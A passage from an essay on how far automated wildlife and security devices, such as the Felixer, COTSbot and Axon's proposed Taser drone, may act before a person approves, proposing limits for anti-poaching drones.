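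Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to settle the argument. Ngwenya asked four public bodies for records on surveillance technology, data sharing and procurement, and none had released any by the time the article appeared. The national parks agency called its policy on such technology "highly confidential". Advance authorisation would need more openness, because villagers cannot object to limits they have not seen.

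### Four objections

The most obvious objection to letting a machine act before a person approves is that it may misidentify its target, and a good detector reduces that risk. People make mistakes too, so an agency should compare the machine's errors with those of tired officers and frightened guards. But the Felixer's errors in new habitats show that a low error rate in one place may not hold in another. Even a detector that recognises people perfectly can't tell a poacher from a herder.

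Irreversible harm is an objection to some automatic actions but not others. Nobody can withdraw a dose of 1080 poison once the gel has landed. Tracked cats in the Sturt trial died within one and a half to seven hours, up to 700 metres from the device. Regulators accept this because the purpose is to kill cats and most animals dosed by mistake would survive. An automatic camera flight does no comparable harm, so this is no reason to forbid it.

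Unlike a cat, a person can surrender or produce a permit, and much of the law on force assumes that officers will give them the chance. A designer might add a loudspeaker warning and a 30-second delay, which would help a poacher who understands the warning and wants to give up, but not someone who is deaf, speaks another language or has an injured leg. The case of the young man at Kaziranga shows that a person may fail to respond for innocent reasons. A human therefore has to be able to judge why someone has not responded before the machine uses force.

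The fourth objection is that agencies gradually widen a machine's powers. Widening them is not always bad. The parks service in New South Wales relaxed the Felixer's settings after two years of data, and COTSbot's developers moved from approving injections to monitoring them. In both cases the target and the place stayed much the same. The danger is greater when a company or agency proposes a new, untested use, as with a plan for armed drones in the United States.

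### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, spent more than a year discussing Taser-armed drones with its AI ethics board, a group of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. A majority advised against a pilot study, according to The Markup (2023). A few weeks later, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, then publicly proposed using the drones to stop mass shootings (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*), a use the board had never considered.

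According to the newsletter article *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, the drone in Smith's earlier book on the idea would launch automatically when a microphone with AI detected gunfire. Launching automatically does not mean firing automatically, but it would put a weapon in the air because of a gunshot alert, which can be unreliable. Nine board members resigned, arguing that the plan had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem" and that its surveillance would harm communities that police already watch too closely.

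*Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Axon halted the project on 6 June 2022. Smith was more cautious, saying the company was "pausing work on this project", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Taser drone plans halted after ethics board resignations*. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reports. The purchase gives Axon more expertise in drones than it had in 2022, but it does not show that the company has returned to the Taser plan.

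Smith had a stronger case for acting quickly than a nature reserve would, because a school gunman kills people within minutes and an agency might accept a considerable risk of error to stop him. A poacher walking towards a rhino seldom threatens a person's life at that moment. "Less lethal" weapons can also pose additional dangers in the bush, where a shock could drop a man into a river or leave him helpless near lions, and tear gas could scatter a group in the dark.

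An agency that wants to avoid gradually expanding what its drones may do would do well to exclude weapons from the start, because a drone with no weapon mount cannot be armed by changing its settings.

### What a reserve could authorise in advance

A person could reasonably authorise observation flights in advance. When both the thermal cameras and the ground sensors detect something, the reserve that uses them could let its drone take off, film from a fixed height and return. A person would still have to approve a spoken warning, a patrol or a low pass, if the reserve allowed low passes at all. Kazi ya Tembo's elephant drones similarly have a pilot throughout even a mild attempt to move an animal.

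The reserve could borrow most of the Felixer's conditions. For the first two weeks, the drone would stay in its box while the software recorded each launch it would have made. At about nine confirmed alerts a night, staff could check about 130 and estimate the share of real alerts to within about nine percentage points. They should count errors separately for rangers, herders and tourists. Two weeks would be too short to reveal a mistake that happens once a season, which is another reason to limit the permission to observation flights.

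A nightly cap of 15 flights would serve the same purpose as the cartridge limit. The drone would rarely reach the cap on an ordinary night, but the cap would stop a broken sensor from keeping it in the air until morning. Signs and village meetings would tell people that the drone may launch by itself, what it records and whom to call. If nobody is awake to watch the video, the incident stays open and the system takes no further action.

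The permission should also end when the system changes. The Felixers in Sturt received 11 software upgrades during the trial, some of which improved how they recognised cats, so an error rate measured in the first year did not necessarily apply in the third. A reserve that installs a new detector, moves the drone to another fence or wants to use it to follow people should require a person's approval again until it has repeated the test.
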